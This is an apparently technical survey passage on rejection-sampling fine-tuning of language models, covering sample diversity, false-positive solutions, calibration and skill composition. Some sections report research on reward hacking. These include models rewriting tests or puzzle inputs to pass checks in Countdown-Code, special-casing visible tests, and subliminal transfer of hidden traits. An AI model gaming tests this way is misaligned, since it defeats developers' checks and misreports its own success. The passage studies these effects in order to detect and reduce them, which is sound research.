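Gurung and colleagues kept only the training problems from the Cobalt set that Qwen3-4B had solved at most twice in 64 attempts, which they call frontier problems. With four samples per problem, GROOT solved 155 of the 1,833, compared with 60 for ordinary sampling at temperature 1.5. They estimate that ordinary sampling would need about 26 samples per problem to match GROOT, assuming that the number of solved problems grows in proportion to the number of samples. The true figure is probably lower, perhaps 17, because 16 times as many samples solved only about six times as many problems.

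They then fine-tuned the model on the correct responses and tested it on two other programming benchmarks, LiveCodeBench and OJBench. The table shows averages over the two, in percent.

| Training data | Examples | Pass@64, frontier problems | Pass@64, all problems | Pass@1, all problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (Qwen3-4B) | – | 5.2 | 34.3 | 21.8 |
| Four ordinary samples per problem | 44 | 5.2 | 34.2 | 21.4 |
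| 64 ordinary samples, temperature 1.5 | 1,080 | 7.9 | 36.0 | 21.9 |
| GROOT, four samples | 220 | 15.5 | 40.9 | 20.6 |
| Verbalized Sampling, four samples | 194 | 17.5 | 42.0 | 20.9 |

About 200 examples from planned approaches improved pass@64 far more than 1,080 ordinary ones. The frontier figures somewhat overstate every trained model's improvement because they cover problems the base model is bad at, and a model of equal ability with different strengths would also do better on those. The results on all problems avoid this bias and still show a gain of 6.6 to 7.7 points. Pass@1 fell by about a point, so the change doesn't help a user who wants a single answer.

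The planning response adds about a quarter to the compute used to sample each problem. This extra compute can't explain the advantage, since doubling the ordinary samples to eight left frontier pass@64 at 5.3%. Drawing eight planned samples instead of four didn't help either (14.7% for GROOT and 15.9% for Verbalized Sampling).

The experiment used only training problems that the model almost never solves. The experiment therefore doesn't show what planning would add to an ordinary RFT dataset, where most examples come from problems the model solves often.

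### Does variety matter more than correctness?

Gurung and colleagues also trained some models on all the responses and others on only the incorrect ones. The table shows pass@64 on the held-out frontier problems.

| Source of the samples | Correct only | All | Incorrect only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, 64 samples at temperature 1.5 | 7.9% | 6.5% | 7.4% |
| GROOT, four samples | 15.5% | 12.3% | 12.8% |
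| Verbalized Sampling, four samples | 17.5% | 12.5% | 14.8% |

Incorrect programs from planned approaches made better training data than correct programs from ordinary sampling. Gurung and colleagues conclude that diversity can matter more than correctness. Among the planned samples, correct programs still beat incorrect ones by 2.7 points with both methods. But switching from ordinary to planned sampling, with correct programs only, added 7.6 to 9.6 points.

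Those 7.6 to 9.6 points reflect every difference between the two kinds of sample, not only variety. For the planned samples, the model also analysed the problem in a separate response before solving it. The ordinary samples used the same solving prompt without an approach in it. The paper lacks a suitable control, such as having the model plan just as carefully but use the same approach for all four samples, or plan once for each sample without being asked for different approaches.

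One of its examples suggests that the analysis matters. The task is to count how many of up to 200,000 trains on a railway line stay within each of up to 100,000 stretches of track. Without a plan, the model failed in all eight attempts. The one printed in the paper checks every train for every stretch, which is far too slow. The first approach in GROOT's plan was the same slow method, but the plan also included an estimate that it would take 20 billion operations. The program written from that plan instead sorted the trains and used a much faster data structure, and it passed. Another program passed although the approach in its plan was labelled invalid there. In this example, the plan seems to have helped because it included a warning about a problem, not because it supplied a strategy.

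Longer reasoning is another possible explanation. On Cobalt problems, 28% of the GROOT-trained model's answers and 33% of the Verbalized Sampling model's reached the limit of about 8,000 tokens, compared with 3% for both the base model and the model trained on four ordinary samples. Doubling the limit raised frontier pass@64 to 20.1% and 22.8%, respectively. The GROOT and Verbalized Sampling models evidently write much more before they answer, which could help on hard problems even if their strategies were no more varied.

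The incorrect-only programming models also probably trained on about 30 times as many examples as the correct-only ones. Four samples for each of 1,833 problems make about 7,300 responses, nearly all of them wrong, and Gurung and colleagues describe matching the sizes of the sets only for a second task. Size can't fully explain the results, because incorrect ordinary samples were even more plentiful and helped little.

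In the second task, the model plans the next 200 words or so of a novel, and a plan scores well if it makes the real text easier to predict. The measure is the share of passages for which at least one of 32 plans improves the prediction by 10%. Training on the best ordinary plans gave 9.1%, close to the base model's 9.5%. The best GROOT plans gave 15.4%, a random choice of GROOT plans 14.1% and the worst ones 11.1%. With equal numbers of examples, using the worst plans instead of the best removed about two thirds of GROOT's advantage over ordinary sampling and nearly half of Verbalized Sampling's. Quality mattered more here than in the programming runs, though training on the worst plans from either method still gave better results than training on the best ordinary ones.

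Wrong answers can also be useful training data without any attempt to vary them. *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words* (2026) reports that models trained only on incorrect long reasoning gained most of the improvement that correct reasoning gave. *Shape of Thought* (2025) found that training on wrong reasoning from a more capable model could work better than training on correct human solutions, and attributes this to the wrong reasoning being closer to what the trained model would write. *Hint Tuning* (2026) attributes a similar result to variety, but it compares 1,000 unfiltered examples with 421 correct ones, so the number of examples could also explain the result. The success of training on only incorrect answers is therefore weak evidence that variety helps.

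### A larger teacher and later reinforcement learning

Gurung and colleagues also had a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters write the training answers. With the doubled token limit, training on four ordinary samples from this teacher raised frontier pass@64 on the held-out benchmarks to 13.4%, compared with 5.8% for four ordinary samples from the small model. The small model's planned samples did better than either, at 20.1% and 22.8%. On Cobalt, the source of the training problems, the teacher's ordinary samples did about as well as GROOT (39.3% and 39.5%).

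The paper's most surprising claim is that training on the small model's incorrect planned samples works better than training on the teacher's ordinary ones, but this depends on the benchmark. With the standard token limit, the incorrect samples led to scores of 12.8% and 14.8% on the held-out benchmarks, compared with 12.4% for the teacher's. The lower score, from GROOT, is ahead by less than half a point. On Cobalt, the teacher's samples did better, with 36.5% against 26.4% and 29.1%.

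Combining planning with the large teacher lowered the Qwen model's results to about 18%. In a repeat with Nemotron 3 Nano, a 4-billion-parameter NVIDIA model, a larger teacher instead raised GROOT from 19.9% to 25.7% and Verbalized Sampling from 20.8% to 27.4%. Gurung and colleagues suggest this is because the Nemotron teacher reasons more like its student.

They then continued training with reinforcement learning, using the MaxRL objective. The table again shows pass@64 on held-out frontier problems, with a separate set of problems for each model.

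| Fine-tuning before reinforcement learning | Qwen3-4B: before | After | Nemotron: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.2% | 11.4% | 9.8% | 30.3% |
| Four ordinary samples | 5.2% | 10.9% | 8.8% | 33.3% |
| GROOT | 15.5% | 18.0% | 19.9% | 31.0% |
| Verbalized Sampling | 17.5% | 16.0% | 20.8% | 33.6% |

For Qwen, the planned data kept a clear lead, although the Verbalized Sampling model lost some of its range. For Nemotron, the lead vanished, and planning mainly saved time. The Verbalized Sampling model reached a pass@8 of 40% on validation problems after 28 steps, compared with 64 for the model trained on ordinary samples. Varied data may therefore give a long reinforcement learning run a faster start without producing a better final model.

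### Variety without a separate plan

The method in *Don't Repeat Yourself* creates variety without a planning step. The model writes five solutions to each programming problem in sequence, and each time it sees its earlier solutions and is asked for a different one. It is then trained on all five by plain fine-tuning, with the earlier solutions removed from the prompt and no check for correctness. A control model was trained on five solutions that it wrote independently, also with a request for variety in the prompt.

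| Benchmark | Pass@100 before | Change with sequential solutions | Change with independent solutions | Pass@1 before and after sequential training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval+ | 85.1% | +10.8 | +0.7 | 75.7%, 73.5% |
| MBPP+ | 74.9% | +12.5 | +1.8 | 66.5%, 64.8% |
| DS-1000 | 50.7% | +12.4 | −3.4 | 35.7%, 29.3% |

In these tests the model trained on the benchmark problems, but the gains also appeared when Fithian and colleagues trained on half of each benchmark and tested on the other half. The correct programs also differed more in structure. On HumanEval+, the average structural difference between them rose from 0.07 to 0.26 on a scale from 0 to 1, while increasing the temperature to 2.6 raised it only to 0.18.

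This is better evidence for variety than the GROOT experiments provide. Pass@1 fell on all three benchmarks, but it should have risen if earlier solutions were also helping the model notice its mistakes. Filtering out the incorrect solutions made relatively little difference.

*From Noise to Diversity* (2026) reports a smaller gain in a test of ordinary RFT, which uses only correct answers. Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct solved more of the hard training problems when random embeddings were injected during sampling. Fine-tuning on the resulting correct answers gave 1.66 points more than fine-tuning on correct answers from normal sampling. Part of that gain probably comes from covering more problems, since the new samples changed both how many problems the model solved and how it solved them.

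### DIVE and multi-agent fine-tuning

Two methods from 2025 aim for variety over several rounds of training. In *DIVE*, Qin, Liu and Liu (2025) trained Mistral-7B for up to six rounds, choosing each round's training data from the samples of all earlier rounds. They first removed responses whose embeddings lay far from the rest, because choosing only for variety had selected poor answers and lowered accuracy. They then built a set of up to five responses, adding at each step the one that increased variety the most.

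DIVE pairs correct with incorrect responses and trains on them with DPO plus the ordinary loss on the correct ones, rather than with plain fine-tuning. The table compares DIVE with the same training on randomly chosen pairs, using 50 samples per problem and the best round of each method.

| | GSM8K, random choice | GSM8K, DIVE | MATH, random choice | MATH, DIVE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distinct n-grams in correct answers | 0.309 | 0.448 | 0.612 | 0.692 |
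| Embedding distance between correct answers | 0.106 | 0.152 | 0.228 | 0.273 |
| Pass@1 | 71.8% | 72.2% | 18.6% | 19.4% |
| Pass@50 | 97.5% | 97.2% | 60.6% | 58.6% |

DIVE raised variety by 13 to 45%, but the model solved no more problems in 50 attempts. DIVE selects from what the model has already sampled, so it can preserve variety more easily than it can add new methods. Keeping earlier samples and adding 10 new ones per problem each round gave more varied models than drawing 10, 20 and eventually 60 fresh samples per round, even though it used only 60 samples per problem in total instead of 210. Later models had apparently stopped writing some of the solutions that earlier ones had found.

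*Multiagent Finetuning* (Subramaniam, Du and colleagues, 2025) uses several copies of one model to produce varied answers. Three copies answer each question, and three critics then revise the answers after reading summaries of the others' answers. A majority vote on the final answers replaces the answer key. Each of the first three copies trains by plain fine-tuning on its own initial answers that match the vote, so the copies gradually become more different from one another. The critics train on whole exchanges, including some that start with a wrong answer and end with the right one.

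On problems from the three easier levels of MATH, the group built from Phi-3, a 4-billion-parameter model, improved from 58.8% after one round to 66.0% after five. A single model trained on the pooled answers peaked after the first round and then declined. Most of the first-round improvement came from debate, since Phi-3 scored 45.6% alone and 53.4% when untrained copies debated. Debating copies of a single fine-tuned model scored 56.8%, only two points below the 58.8% for separately trained copies, and each figure has a standard error of about two points. Separately trained copies also scored higher with the other three base models, by 3.3 to 5.0 points, so separate training probably helps.

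Neither raising the single model's temperature to 2 nor giving each copy of an untrained model its own label in the prompt matched these results. But the method needs six models at test time as well as in training. The variety comes from differences between the models, and accuracy was measured for the group, so the figures don't show that any single model learned to solve problems in more ways.

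## What gets past a check of the final answer?

A solution that reaches the right answer through faulty reasoning still passes the verifier, and the model then learns to reproduce it. These false positives are rare on problems the model usually solves, but they can outnumber sound solutions on problems it rarely solves. Some unwanted traits would pass even a perfect check because they are unrelated to whether the answer is correct.

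### Right answers from wrong reasoning

Crossing out the two sixes in 16/64 leaves 1/4, which happens to be correct. In *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025) give this as an example of numerical coincidence, one of six kinds of flaw they found in the reasoning behind correct answers. The answers came from a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model trained by reinforcement learning with a reward for the right final answer.

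| Flaw | Example | Count |
|---|---|---|
| Unchecked precondition | Dividing by x without checking that x isn't zero | 34 |
| Numerical coincidence | Cancelling the sixes in 16/64 | 22 |
| Generalizing from a few cases | Testing n = 1, 2 and 3, then asserting the rule for all n | 21 |
| Miracle step | Stating the right value after confused steps that don't lead to it | 21 |
| Unproven assumption | Assuming that a triangle is equilateral, which turns out to be the case that matters | 18 |
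| Harmless error | Finding x = −5 instead of 5 when the question asks for the absolute value | 15 |

Miracle steps are probably the worst of these to train on, because the reasoning contributes nothing to the answer. Mang and colleagues suspected that the model had memorized some answers, so they had it answer without reasoning and collected its 64 most likely answers. These included the right answer for 83% of the problems whose solutions had miracle steps, compared with 63% of those whose solutions had other flaws. This is consistent with memorization during pre-training but doesn't prove it.

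Lucky guesses matter most when there are few possible answers. The recommender pipeline in *Reasoning Reranking with Semantic IDs as the Sole Item Representation* accepts a response if it puts the known right item first, which a random order sometimes does. It also rejects responses with an empty rationale, which is a crude check for missing reasoning but takes little compute. Prompt coverage fell sharply as the lists grew longer. Guessing would produce that pattern, although longer lists are also harder to sort.

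In programming, the equivalent is code that returns the expected outputs for the visible tests, or that changes the tests themselves.

### Why hard problems suffer most

Suppose that a fraction f of wrong samples passes the verifier, and that p is the rate of truly correct samples. The false share of accepted samples is then

(1 − p)f / (p + (1 − p)f).

The table applies this to the three prompts from earlier, with f = 5% and eight draws each.

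| Success rate | False share | Keep-all: false / accepted | One per prompt: false / accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.6% | 0.04 / 7.2 | 0.01 / 1.00 |
| 0.3 | 10% | 0.28 / 2.7 | 0.10 / 0.96 |
| 0.02 | 71% | 0.39 / 0.55 | 0.31 / 0.44 |
| Total | | 0.71 / 10.5 (7%) | 0.42 / 2.4 (17%) |

Keeping one answer per prompt more than doubles the share of false positives in the dataset, because it gives the hard prompt more weight. Sampling until every prompt has an accepted answer raises the share to 27%. Balancing a dataset by difficulty therefore increases the share of false positives unless the verifier is perfect.

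The chance that a wrong attempt passes, f, varies between problems. Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mining or Synthesis?*, had people check accepted answers to mathematics problems, grouped by how many attempts the model needed before one passed. The false share was 28% for problems that took two attempts, 35% for three or four, and 49% for five to eight. If f were constant, the false share would be seven times as high when one attempt in eight passes as when one in two does. The measured share rose much less, which suggests that wrong attempts at harder problems pass less often, perhaps because the answers are harder to guess.

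*Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) also found, using human checks, that the share of correct answers with flawed reasoning rose with problem difficulty. The share was especially high for pass@k, where one lucky answer is enough. For the Qwen3 model that Mang and colleagues studied, pass@1024 on the 2024 AIME fell by 31 points to 26.7% when a judge also checked the reasoning. Some of the pass@k gains reported for RFT models may therefore come from lucky answers.

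### What flawed solutions do to the trained model

Uesato, Kushman and colleagues made an early measurement in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022). They ran a STaR-style loop on GSM8K with a 70-billion-parameter model, drawing 96 samples per problem and keeping every one with the right answer. People then checked the reasoning behind 200 correct answers from each trained model.

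The model from the loop made a mistake in 19.8% of these solutions, compared with 11.4% for a model fine-tuned on human solutions. Their final answers were wrong about equally often (23.5% and 22.3%), so checking only final answers would have missed the difference. These measurements are rough, because the raters often disagreed. Counting only mistakes that both raters saw lowers the 19.8% to 7.9%, and counting those that either saw raises it to 31.7%. When the loop started from the model trained on human solutions and kept one random correct answer per problem, the mistake rate was 12.1%. Starting with a model that reasons well may protect against later damage, but the two loops also used different selection rules.

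In *Smaller, Weaker, Yet Better*, Bansal, Hosseini and colleagues (2024) asked whether a dataset with more false positives trains a worse model. They sampled solutions from Gemma2-9B and Gemma2-27B with equal compute, which gave three times as many samples from the smaller model. The smaller model's data covered more problems and contained more distinct solutions, but its false-positive rate was 7 percentage points higher on MATH and 2 points higher on GSM8K. These figures come from the researchers' own ratings of 50 solutions per model, so 7 points is only three or four solutions. Gemini 1.5 Pro's ratings of 500 solutions showed a similar trend.

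The smaller model's data nevertheless gave better results in nearly every comparison. Even Gemma2-27B improved more when trained on this data than on its own solutions, with relative gains of 4 to 6% on MATH. Gemini also judged the trained models' reasoning, and training on the less reliable data did not lead to more false positives. A moderate increase in flawed solutions therefore did no visible harm when the data also covered more problems. But both datasets contained false positives, so the experiment doesn't show how removing them would have affected the results.

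Bansal and colleagues also ran one of the few direct tests of how many answers to keep. They sampled 30 solutions per MATH problem and trained Gemma2-9B either on all the correct ones, about 11 distinct solutions per problem, or on just one per problem. Keeping all of them gave better results, as it did for two other Gemma models trained on the same data. The researchers credit the variety of the solutions, but two other differences may have contributed. The number of training steps was fixed, so the model trained on one solution per problem saw each solution more often. Keeping one per problem also raises the false share, by the calculation above.

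### Programs that cheat the tests

Contamination can matter much more if reinforcement learning follows. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) built a task with two files. One contains an arithmetic puzzle, where the model must combine given numbers to reach a target, and the other contains the test. The model can edit both, so it can solve the puzzle, change the puzzle's numbers to make it easy, or rewrite the test to accept anything. A separate check, hidden from the model, shows which it did.

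OpenAI's o4-mini wrote 16,000 solutions, and 15,599 passed the test. About 1.2% of the passing solutions were cheats, which o4-mini used when it couldn't find a real solution. Khalifa and colleagues fine-tuned other models on all the passing solutions, then trained them with reinforcement learning using the same flawed test.

Six of the eight models studied did not learn to cheat when they went straight into reinforcement learning, but several of these six did when they went through the fine-tuning first. They started with almost no cheating, but Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct ended up cheating on 96% of the puzzles. Llama 3.1 8B still hardly ever cheated. Removing the 1.2% before fine-tuning kept Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's cheating near zero through the same reinforcement learning, and the model solved about 78% of the puzzles, more than under any other remedy.

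This was distillation, since another model wrote the data. In RFT, the cheats would be ones the model already produces occasionally, so fine-tuning would teach it less that is new. But many pipelines run RFT just before reinforcement learning, so the model would begin that stage more likely to cheat. Removing the cheats takes fairly little work, because the developer has to check a fixed dataset only once. For this task, comparing both files with the originals is enough, because every cheat changes either the test or the numbers in the puzzle.

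### Checking the steps

Having people read a model's reasoning is the most reliable way to find flaws in it, but it is slow. Uesato and colleagues collected labels for 9,856 steps in 1,560 solutions, after discarding about a fifth of the data because of disagreements and ambiguous problems. They trained a reward model on these labels and used it to choose the best of 96 samples from the model trained on human solutions. Among solutions with correct final answers, the share with reasoning errors fell from 11.4% to 3.5%.

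A reward model trained only on whether final answers were right did nearly as well, at 4.4%. Its scores agreed better with human judgments of the steps than with the final-answer labels it had learned from. This may be because bad steps usually lead to wrong answers, so a model trained on many examples learns to recognize bad steps. Uesato and colleagues warn that this result may be specific to GSM8K. If it holds more widely, a developer could screen accepted samples without paying for step labels.

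Language models can also judge the reasoning, but weak judges miss many flaws. On the hardest group of problems in Rao and colleagues' study, people found that 49% of accepted answers were false. The figure was 24% with a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model as the judge and 13% with Qwen2.5-72B. Stronger judges do better. When Mang and colleagues compared Gemini 2.5 Pro's judgments with those of human experts, the model's F1 score was 0.90 (F1 combines the share of flaws found with the share of flagged flaws that are real, and 1 is perfect).

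Mang and colleagues estimate that having Gemini score every step directly would take about 200 calls per problem. To avoid this, they had Gemini write a marking scheme, or rubric, in one call per problem, and a 4-billion-parameter model then used it to score each solution from 0 to 10. This model reached an F1 of 0.69, while a model of the same size with only a list of typical flaws reached 0.55. Among solutions with the top score, 17.6% were still false positives.

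In reinforcement learning, rewarding the rubric score instead of the final answer cut miracle steps from 175 to 50. Harmless errors rose from 67 to 118, which the researchers attributed to longer, more detailed solutions. They did not test the rubrics as a filter for RFT.

A developer who finds a bad step doesn't have to discard the whole solution. In *Step Rejection Fine-Tuning*, Slinko, Zavidnyi and colleagues (2026) had a language model judge each step of a software agent's failed runs, which ordinary RFT throws away. They left the bad steps in the text but excluded them from the loss, so the model learned to recover from mistakes without learning to make them. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, the method raised the share solved by 3.7 percentage points, to 32.2%, while ordinary RFT raised it by 2.4. The same masking could apply to mistakes in runs that pass.

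### Comparing samples

Checking whether samples agree takes less extra compute, since the pipeline has usually drawn them already. *Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* describes favoring queries on which the samples agree, to avoid lucky guesses. In the three-prompt example, suppose the developer keeps one answer per prompt, but only if at least two of the eight samples pass. The false share of the dataset falls from 17% to 8%. The rule also removes more than three quarters of the hard prompt's sound examples, because it works mainly by dropping hard prompts. It also can't catch a mistake that the model makes every time, such as never checking for division by zero.

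If the program stops at the first answer that passes the check, there is no second sample to compare it with, but the number of failed attempts can still help identify false answers. In the human checks by Rao and colleagues, an answer that took five to eight attempts was nearly twice as likely to be false as one that took two. A developer could use a stronger judge only for answers that took many attempts.

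Separating sound answers from lucky ones requires some information from outside the verifier. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) shows that in reinforcement learning, the training record isn't enough to identify which accepted answers are truly correct, even if it includes every sample, probability and gradient. The verifier gives a false positive and a sound answer the same label, so the same record fits different assumptions about which is which. The argument also applies to RFT. Agreement between samples helps only if lucky answers are less consistent than sound ones, and the record alone can't establish that.

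### Unwanted traits in correct answers

Training on answers that are all correct can still make a model behave worse. Azarbal and colleagues (2025), in *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, gave GPT-4o-mini programming problems with one wrong visible test case. An honest solution fails that test, while a hack passes it by handling it as a special case.

1. Sample solutions with a system prompt that tells the model to pass the tests even if it has to special-case them. This produced hacks 28% of the time.
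2. Keep only honest solutions, using ten samples per problem, a language model as judge and a manual check. This left 146 examples.
3. Fine-tune the model on them with the instruction to hack removed from the prompt.

The trained model hacked more often than the original on new problems of the same kind, probably because of the reasoning before the code in its training examples. All of the examples ended in an honest solution, but half mentioned the test cases, and 32% stated an intention to pass them. The researchers did not test this explanation directly by training on the code without the reasoning.

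Ordinary RFT trains on the same prompt that produced the samples. Hacking decreased in the experiment's control, which did the same. The result is therefore a reason for caution about changing the prompt between sampling and training, as STaR does with its hints and planning methods do with hidden instructions. The effect also depends on the model. When Azarbal and colleagues trained other models on GPT-4o-mini's honest solutions, hacking rose for GPT-4o but fell for GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which had hacked often before training. In every model, though, removing the instruction led to more hacking than leaving it in.

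Azarbal and other colleagues later used the effect in reverse. Their method samples responses with a prompt that discourages bad behavior, then trains the model to give them in reply to a more permissive prompt.

In subliminal learning, a model picks up a trait from training text that has no visible connection to that trait. Cloud and colleagues discovered the effect in 2025. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the setup and tests its limits. A model with a system prompt saying that it loves cats continues lists of random numbers. A filter removes everything except three-digit numbers and separators. A copy of the model without that system prompt then trains on the filtered lists and afterwards names cats as its favorite animal more often.

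Nief and colleagues found that the effect is real but depends on how the model is trained and tested. For wolves, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's rate rose from 8.9% to as much as 50.4%, but only to about 13% when the test left out the standard system prompt used in training. The effect also varied with the size of the LoRA adapter and disappeared when they trained all the weights. Cloud and colleagues also found the effect in GPT-4.1 models, but OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works, so it is unclear whether the same limits apply there.

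Ordinary RFT lacks the main condition for this kind of transfer, a difference between the model that writes the data and the model that trains on them. Nief and colleagues cite earlier work in which the trait passed through the tokens that the two models predicted differently. In a first round of RFT, the same model writes the data and trains on them, and the average first update points towards a higher success rate. A trait then spreads only if it is linked to success. For example, if 20% of samples mention the tests, and these pass 60% of the time while the others pass 45% of the time, 25% of the accepted samples will mention the tests.

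Pipelines that return to the original weights, as in *DeepSeek-R1*, leave more room for hidden transfer. Any other habits the first model picked up in reinforcement learning could pass to the new one along with the reasoning. These pipelines resemble the subliminal learning setup in this way, but the subliminal learning experiments with numbers don't show how large the effect would be here.

### Overconfidence

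RFT trains only on successes, so the model gets no practice at recognizing its failures. Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026), in *EPICAR*, argue that this makes models overconfident. They asked each model whether its own answer was correct and measured its confidence as

P(yes) / (P(yes) + P(no)).

They report two measures of how well this confidence predicts correctness. Expected calibration error (ECE) groups answers by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy, so lower is better. AUROC is the probability that a random correct answer gets a higher confidence than a random wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than chance. The table shows results on MATH after STaR-style training and after EpiCaR, their proposed remedy.

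| Model | ECE: base | STaR | EpiCaR | AUROC: base | STaR | EpiCaR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-1B | 0.841 | 0.838 | 0.871 | 0.525 | 0.491 | 0.573 |
| Llama-3-3B | 0.376 | 0.382 | 0.108 | 0.555 | 0.562 | 0.568 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.496 | 0.494 | 0.415 | 0.544 | 0.570 | 0.595 |
| Qwen-3-1.7B | 0.101 | 0.124 | 0.297 | 0.408 | 0.430 | 0.637 |
| Qwen-3-4B | 0.093 | 0.273 | 0.137 | 0.676 | 0.765 | 0.835 |
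| Qwen-3-8B | 0.196 | 0.179 | 0.131 | 0.727 | 0.710 | 0.797 |

Yeom and colleagues' results are more mixed than their claim that STaR consistently harms calibration. Calibration error rose sharply for Qwen-3-4B but barely changed for most of the other models, and AUROC improved in four of the six. Overconfidence is therefore a risk to test for after RFT, but it won't always occur.

EpiCaR adds a second task to each round of fine-tuning, in which the model learns to judge whether a sample is correct. Correct samples enter the training set as usual, and every sample, right or wrong, also appears with a yes-or-no question about whether it is correct. This requires no separate verifier model or extra sampling, but it makes the training set larger.

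After three rounds, EpiCaR had a higher AUROC than STaR for all six models, and its accuracy was 0.2 to 4.2 points higher for five of them. Calibration error fell for the four larger models but rose for the two smallest. On GSM8K, which was not part of the training, Qwen-3-8B also became better at ranking its answers by how likely they were to be correct, but its confidence matched its actual accuracy less closely, with calibration error rising from 0.215 to 0.364.

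Better ranking helps when the final answer is chosen by a vote over several samples. With votes weighted by confidence, an 8-billion-parameter EpiCaR model using ten samples matched the accuracy of the STaR model using 30. But the yes and no labels come from the same answer check as the rest of the data. A lucky guess is labeled yes, so the model learns to be confident in flawed reasoning that leads to the right answer.

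## Does the training carry over to new problems, and do wrong answers add anything?

RFT usually improves accuracy on new problems that resemble the training problems. There is less evidence that it helps with harder problems or new combinations of skills. Training on the wrong answers that RFT discards can improve a model further, mainly by keeping its answers varied. However, some ways of training on them don't help, and some make the model worse.

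### Three kinds of new problem

Suppose a model trains on two-step word problems about prices. A new two-step price problem tests whether it can solve unseen problems of the same kind, and a six-step one tests whether it can solve harder ones. If the model has practised prices and unit conversions separately, a problem that needs both tests whether it can combine the two skills.

Most of the test scores in earlier sections measure only how well a model solves unseen problems of the same kind. The training may not carry over to harder problems. Wu and colleagues saw scores on MATH algebra drop after repeated rounds on GSM8K. Part of the drop may come from continuing from the latest weights in every round, since Singh and colleagues got better results outside the training set when they restarted from the base model.

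Harder problems often also need new combinations of skills, so the effects of difficulty and new combinations are hard to separate. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, separated them with Countdown puzzles, in which the model must combine given numbers into an arithmetic expression that equals a target. The structure of the expression shows how the model combined its steps. For example, (a + b) × (c − d) splits the operations evenly between the two sides, while a − (b × (c + d)) puts most of them on the right. After reinforcement learning, models solved puzzles with more numbers than in training and used structures they had not practised. They remained unreliable on expressions with most of the operations on the right.

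*RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) reports a similar pattern for programming. The gains from reinforcement learning carried over to harder variants, though they shrank as difficulty rose, and to problems that combined two practised skills. Success stayed near zero on problems that needed a different kind of solution.

### New combinations of skills

Yin and colleagues trained Llama 2-7B and Qwen2.5-7B on each of three small skills separately: finding the next letter of the alphabet, joining letters together, and multiplying a letter's numerical code. The models then had to use two of the skills at once.

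After ordinary training, a model often applies one skill and stops. To prevent this, the researchers put random letters in some training prompts, where the reasoning for an earlier step would normally appear, so the model learns to apply a skill after other text. At test time, one tag makes it reason once and a second makes it continue.

With this method, called composable chain-of-thought, Qwen solved 96.3% of problems that combined next letters with multiplication, although it had never trained on the combination. After ordinary training on both skills, it solved 3.6%. None of the ordinarily trained model's responses showed the reasoning patterns of both skills, so its main difficulty was moving on to the second skill.

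Yin and colleagues then ran one round of RFT on at most 500 problems per combination. The table shows percent accuracy before and after. "Joint" models were trained on both skills together, and "merged" models add up the weight changes from two separate training runs.

| Starting model | Next letter and multiplication | Joining and next letter | Joining and multiplication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, ordinary, merged | 2.0 → 0.0 | 12.5 → 23.0 | 2.3 → 29.7 |
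| Llama 2, ordinary, joint | 5.0 → 10.1 | 0.0 → 0.0 | 0.0 → 0.0 |
| Llama 2, composable, merged | 16.0 → 72.0 | 19.1 → 46.0 | 3.0 → 40.0 |
| Llama 2, composable, joint | 18.7 → 23.4 | 6.5 → 69.6 | 3.1 → 8.3 |
| Qwen2.5, ordinary, joint | 3.6 → not run | 60.9 → 82.1 | 72.1 → 89.0 |
| Qwen2.5, composable, joint | 96.3 → not run | 63.3 → 86.9 | 74.3 → 88.4 |

Only the scores before RFT measure the ability to combine skills in a new way. RFT trained the models on the same skill combinations that appear in the test, so the scores after RFT measure accuracy on unseen problems of a familiar kind.

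Where accuracy started at zero, it stayed there, as expected if the filter had almost nothing to keep. Above zero, starting accuracy did not predict the gain well. On next letters and multiplication, the merged composable model rose from 16.0% to 72.0%, but the joint one rose only from 18.7% to 23.4%. If each model's success rate were the same on every problem, ten samples per problem would give both models correct answers to more than 80% of the training problems. The joint model's correct answers may instead have come from a narrow group of problems.

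The written reasoning also mattered. Training the ordinary joint Qwen model on the answers alone for the joining and multiplication problems lowered its accuracy from 72.1% to 12.7%, while RFT with the same problems and answer key raised it to 89.0%.

Studies of reinforcement learning also suggest that models need some practice at combining skills. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) concludes that training a model on separate data-structure skills is not enough to teach it to combine them. In *Select and Improve* (2026), reinforcement learning on chains of three to five sub-problems helped only if the earlier fine-tuning data included two-part chains. However, the same paper cites an earlier study in which reinforcement learning did teach a model to combine skills it already had.

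After this practice, reinforcement learning seems to extend a model's ability further than fine-tuning does. *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (2026) reports that adding reinforcement learning after fine-tuning raised accuracy by an average of 40.3 points on unseen combinations, and by much less on combinations from the training data. With the same reinforcement learning budget, accuracy on new combinations was 42.6% after practice on combined tasks, compared with 14.8% after practice on separate skills. In *Composition-RL* (2026), training on pairs of linked problems raised an 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy on chains of three from 46.4% to 73.7%.

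Starting with fine-tuning can still take less compute. *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026) describes models that learn to apply four string functions in a row. Fine-tuning on composed examples brought accuracy to about 40%, and reinforcement learning then raised it to about 50%, using 40 million tokens. Reinforcement learning without the fine-tuning stayed below 3% even with 80 million tokens, because the models rarely produced correct attempts.

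### A model's own answers and a stronger model's

In *RL on Incorrect Synthetic Data Scales the Efficiency of LLM Math Reasoning*, Setlur, Garg and colleagues (2024) compared training on a model's own correct answers with training on a stronger model's. They had GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro write new problems and solutions modeled on GSM8K and MATH, and fine-tuned two 7-billion-parameter models on them. They then drew 100 samples per problem from a fine-tuned model, kept up to four distinct correct ones, and trained the original pre-trained model on those.

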